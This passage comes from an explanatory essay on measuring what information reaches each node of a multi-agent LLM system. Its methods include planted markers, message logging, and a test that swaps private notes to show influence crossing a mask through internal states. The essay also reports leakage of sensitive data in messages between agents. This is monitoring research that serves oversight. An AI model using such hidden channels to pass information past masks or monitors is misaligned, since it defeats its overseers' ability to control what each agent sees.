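One of their tasks is close to the parity example. It asks for the XOR of all the agents' numbers, in which each binary digit is the parity of the corresponding digits in the inputs. In one run, 100 agents submitted 12 different answers. Of the 100, 86 answered 146, and the others gave values from 42 to 238. An agent that lacks just one other agent's number can get a very different result, and it can't tell from the result that a number is missing.

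The number of messages is a poor substitute for checking what arrived. Liu and colleagues define communication density as

$$\frac{\sum_i m_i}{N(N-1)}$$

where $m_i$ is the number of messages agent $i$ sends and $N$ is the number of agents. For 100 agents to learn an XOR, 99 messages to one agent and 99 replies are enough, which is a density of 0.02. Groups of 100 running DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 0.14 across all tasks, seven times as much, and succeeded 18.1% of the time.

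### Planted markers

An evaluator can trace a message by planting a distinctive string in it and searching for that string elsewhere. A long random string found elsewhere almost certainly came from that message. If each of the 1,111 messages in the example tree contains a different string, the evaluator can count how many of these strings appear in a node's input to find how many messages reached that node at least partly word for word.

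A missing marker proves much less, because an exact string is lost when someone rewrites the text or an agent compresses its context, as *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) points out. According to *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026), an agent that delegates a task often rewrites it in its own words instead of quoting it. The alternative in *Who Owns This Agent?* is a marker that consists of a meaning, style or structure, which a trained classifier has to recognise.

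Evaluators also have to check the messages between agents. *AgentLeak* (2026) analysed 4,979 runs of multi-agent systems that handled sensitive data. The leak rate was 68.8% for messages between agents and 27.2% for final outputs, so someone who checked only the final outputs would badly underestimate what the nodes had received.

Models tend to ignore irrelevant nonsense, so a node may not repeat the marker even when it can see it. Lorup (2026), in *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels*, put random strings and absurd claims into one role's private notes and checked whether another role reproduced them. The rate was 0% whether or not the other role could see the notes.

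Yang and colleagues got the opposite result by planting a signal that always matched the right answer during training, then breaking the match at test time. In six versions of the experiment, models that could see the full record followed the signal in 70% to 99% of test cases. In the version where the signal was a value returned by a deep subtask, the full-record model got 7.0% of answers right, while the recursive model, which couldn't see the signal, got 87.3%. This method reveals access much better than planting nonsense does, but it requires training a model for the purpose. For a finished system, searching for markers in a node's input is safer than searching for them in its output.

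### Swapping a part that should be hidden

Lorup's main test applies the idea behind invariance. A model with 7 billion parameters plays a proposer and a verifier, and each writes private notes before making a public statement. A mask is supposed to stop the verifier from reading the proposer's notes. Lorup replaces the proposer's notes $X$ with notes $X'$ from another problem, keeps the public text $P$ and the verifier's text $T$ the same, and measures how much less likely $T$ becomes:

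$$\Delta = \ell(X', P; T) - \ell(X, P; T)$$

Here $\ell$ is the average negative log-probability per token of $T$. If $\Delta$ is positive, the original notes made the verifier's text more likely, so they influenced it somehow. The table compares this test with simpler ones.

| Test | Rate without the mask | Rate with the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Shared four-word phrases | not measured | 84% |
| Shared phrases, minus those in the prompt and public text | 64% | 54% |
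| Planted markers repeated | 0% | 0% |
| Swapped notes | 54.4% | 13.6% |

Shared phrases gave a false positive because both roles were solving the same problem and wrote down the same equations. Only the swap clearly separated the two conditions, but its rate is a share of cases and doesn't measure how many bits got through.

The replacement notes must have the same number of tokens as the originals. Otherwise the later text changes position, which can alter the probabilities even if the verifier can't see the notes. Lorup corrected for this and still found influence from the proposer to the verifier in 25.3% of cases, compared with 2.0% in the other direction. In a larger test on three versions of the model, the rates were 24% to 39% from proposer to verifier and 2% to 7% in the other direction.

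The private notes influenced the verifier through the public statement, even though the statement's words stayed the same. When the model processes those words, its internal states still reflect the private notes that came before, and the verifier can draw on those states. When Lorup blocked the path from the private notes to the public statement, the effect was exactly zero in all 13,734 comparisons. This result is partly true by construction, since the swapped notes then had no route to the verifier, but it does show which route the influence took.

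Nodes that share internal states can therefore receive more than their text contains. This doesn't happen in a tree where each node starts fresh and reads only text, but not every real system works that way. *Capture the lifecycle* (2026) describes how the coding agent Codex can create a subagent as a fork of its parent. The subagent inherits the parent's whole history, so it starts with 100% of what the parent has seen.

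Swaps also need a check for noise. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) considers two runs of the same test that differ only in a random setting inside the software. The verdict should be the same in both, and an evaluator can only find a difference by comparing them. An evaluator should therefore rerun the unchanged computation first, and treat a swap as meaningful only if it changes the output more than the output varies between reruns.

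Changing an early message can also change everything that follows. *Project Ariadne* (2026) alters one step of an agent's reasoning and reruns the agent from that point. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that when several agents interact, their later decisions depend on each other's earlier actions. Keeping all other messages fixed, as Lorup did, measures direct influence on one node, while rerunning everything also includes influence that travels through other nodes.

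In principle, an evaluator can count the source items behind a node's input by swapping them one at a time. Flipping any one of the 1,024 bits changes the parity, but flipping two at once leaves it the same, so an evaluator who changed items in pairs to save time would conclude that the node depends on nothing. An evaluator who flipped 100 randomly chosen bits, one at a time, would have a 36% chance of missing all ten that the other node had read. The test also misses anything that the node read and ignored if the evaluator watches only the node's output.

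### What a live system can measure

A running system can count opened messages and tokens if it logs everything each node sees, which Ought's Patchwork did not do. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that every subtask carry an identifier for the whole job and another for its parent task, so that the logs of different nodes can be connected. An evaluator can then trace the links back from a node and list every source that might have influenced it. The length of this list is an upper limit on the number of sources that did, provided it includes messages that could have arrived but didn't, since their absence can also carry information.

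| Method | What it estimates | Possible on a live system? | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting messages and tokens | Share opened, tokens received | Yes | A log of every view |
| Following links between tasks | Upper limit on source items | Yes | Identifiers on every task |
| Planted markers | Sources copied word for word | Yes | Extra text in real messages |
| Questions about unseen parts | Reconstruction | Yes, on a copy of the node | An evaluator who knows the answers |
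| Swapping a hidden part | Source items that affect the output | No | The full record and a way to replay it |
| He and colleagues' estimate | Mutual information, up to $\log N$ | No | Many documents and the model's probabilities |
| HiddenBench and Silo-Bench | Whether a group can assemble the whole | No | Invented tasks with known answers |

The questions should go to a copy of the node, because the questions are themselves input. A node that is asked to guess what a distant message says learns that the message exists and that someone considers it important.

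The full record creates a security problem because it contains every message that the design kept from individual nodes. A program can swap messages and compare outputs without understanding them, but a person or model that reads the record to interpret the results could encounter the corrupting argument that the small views were meant to break up.
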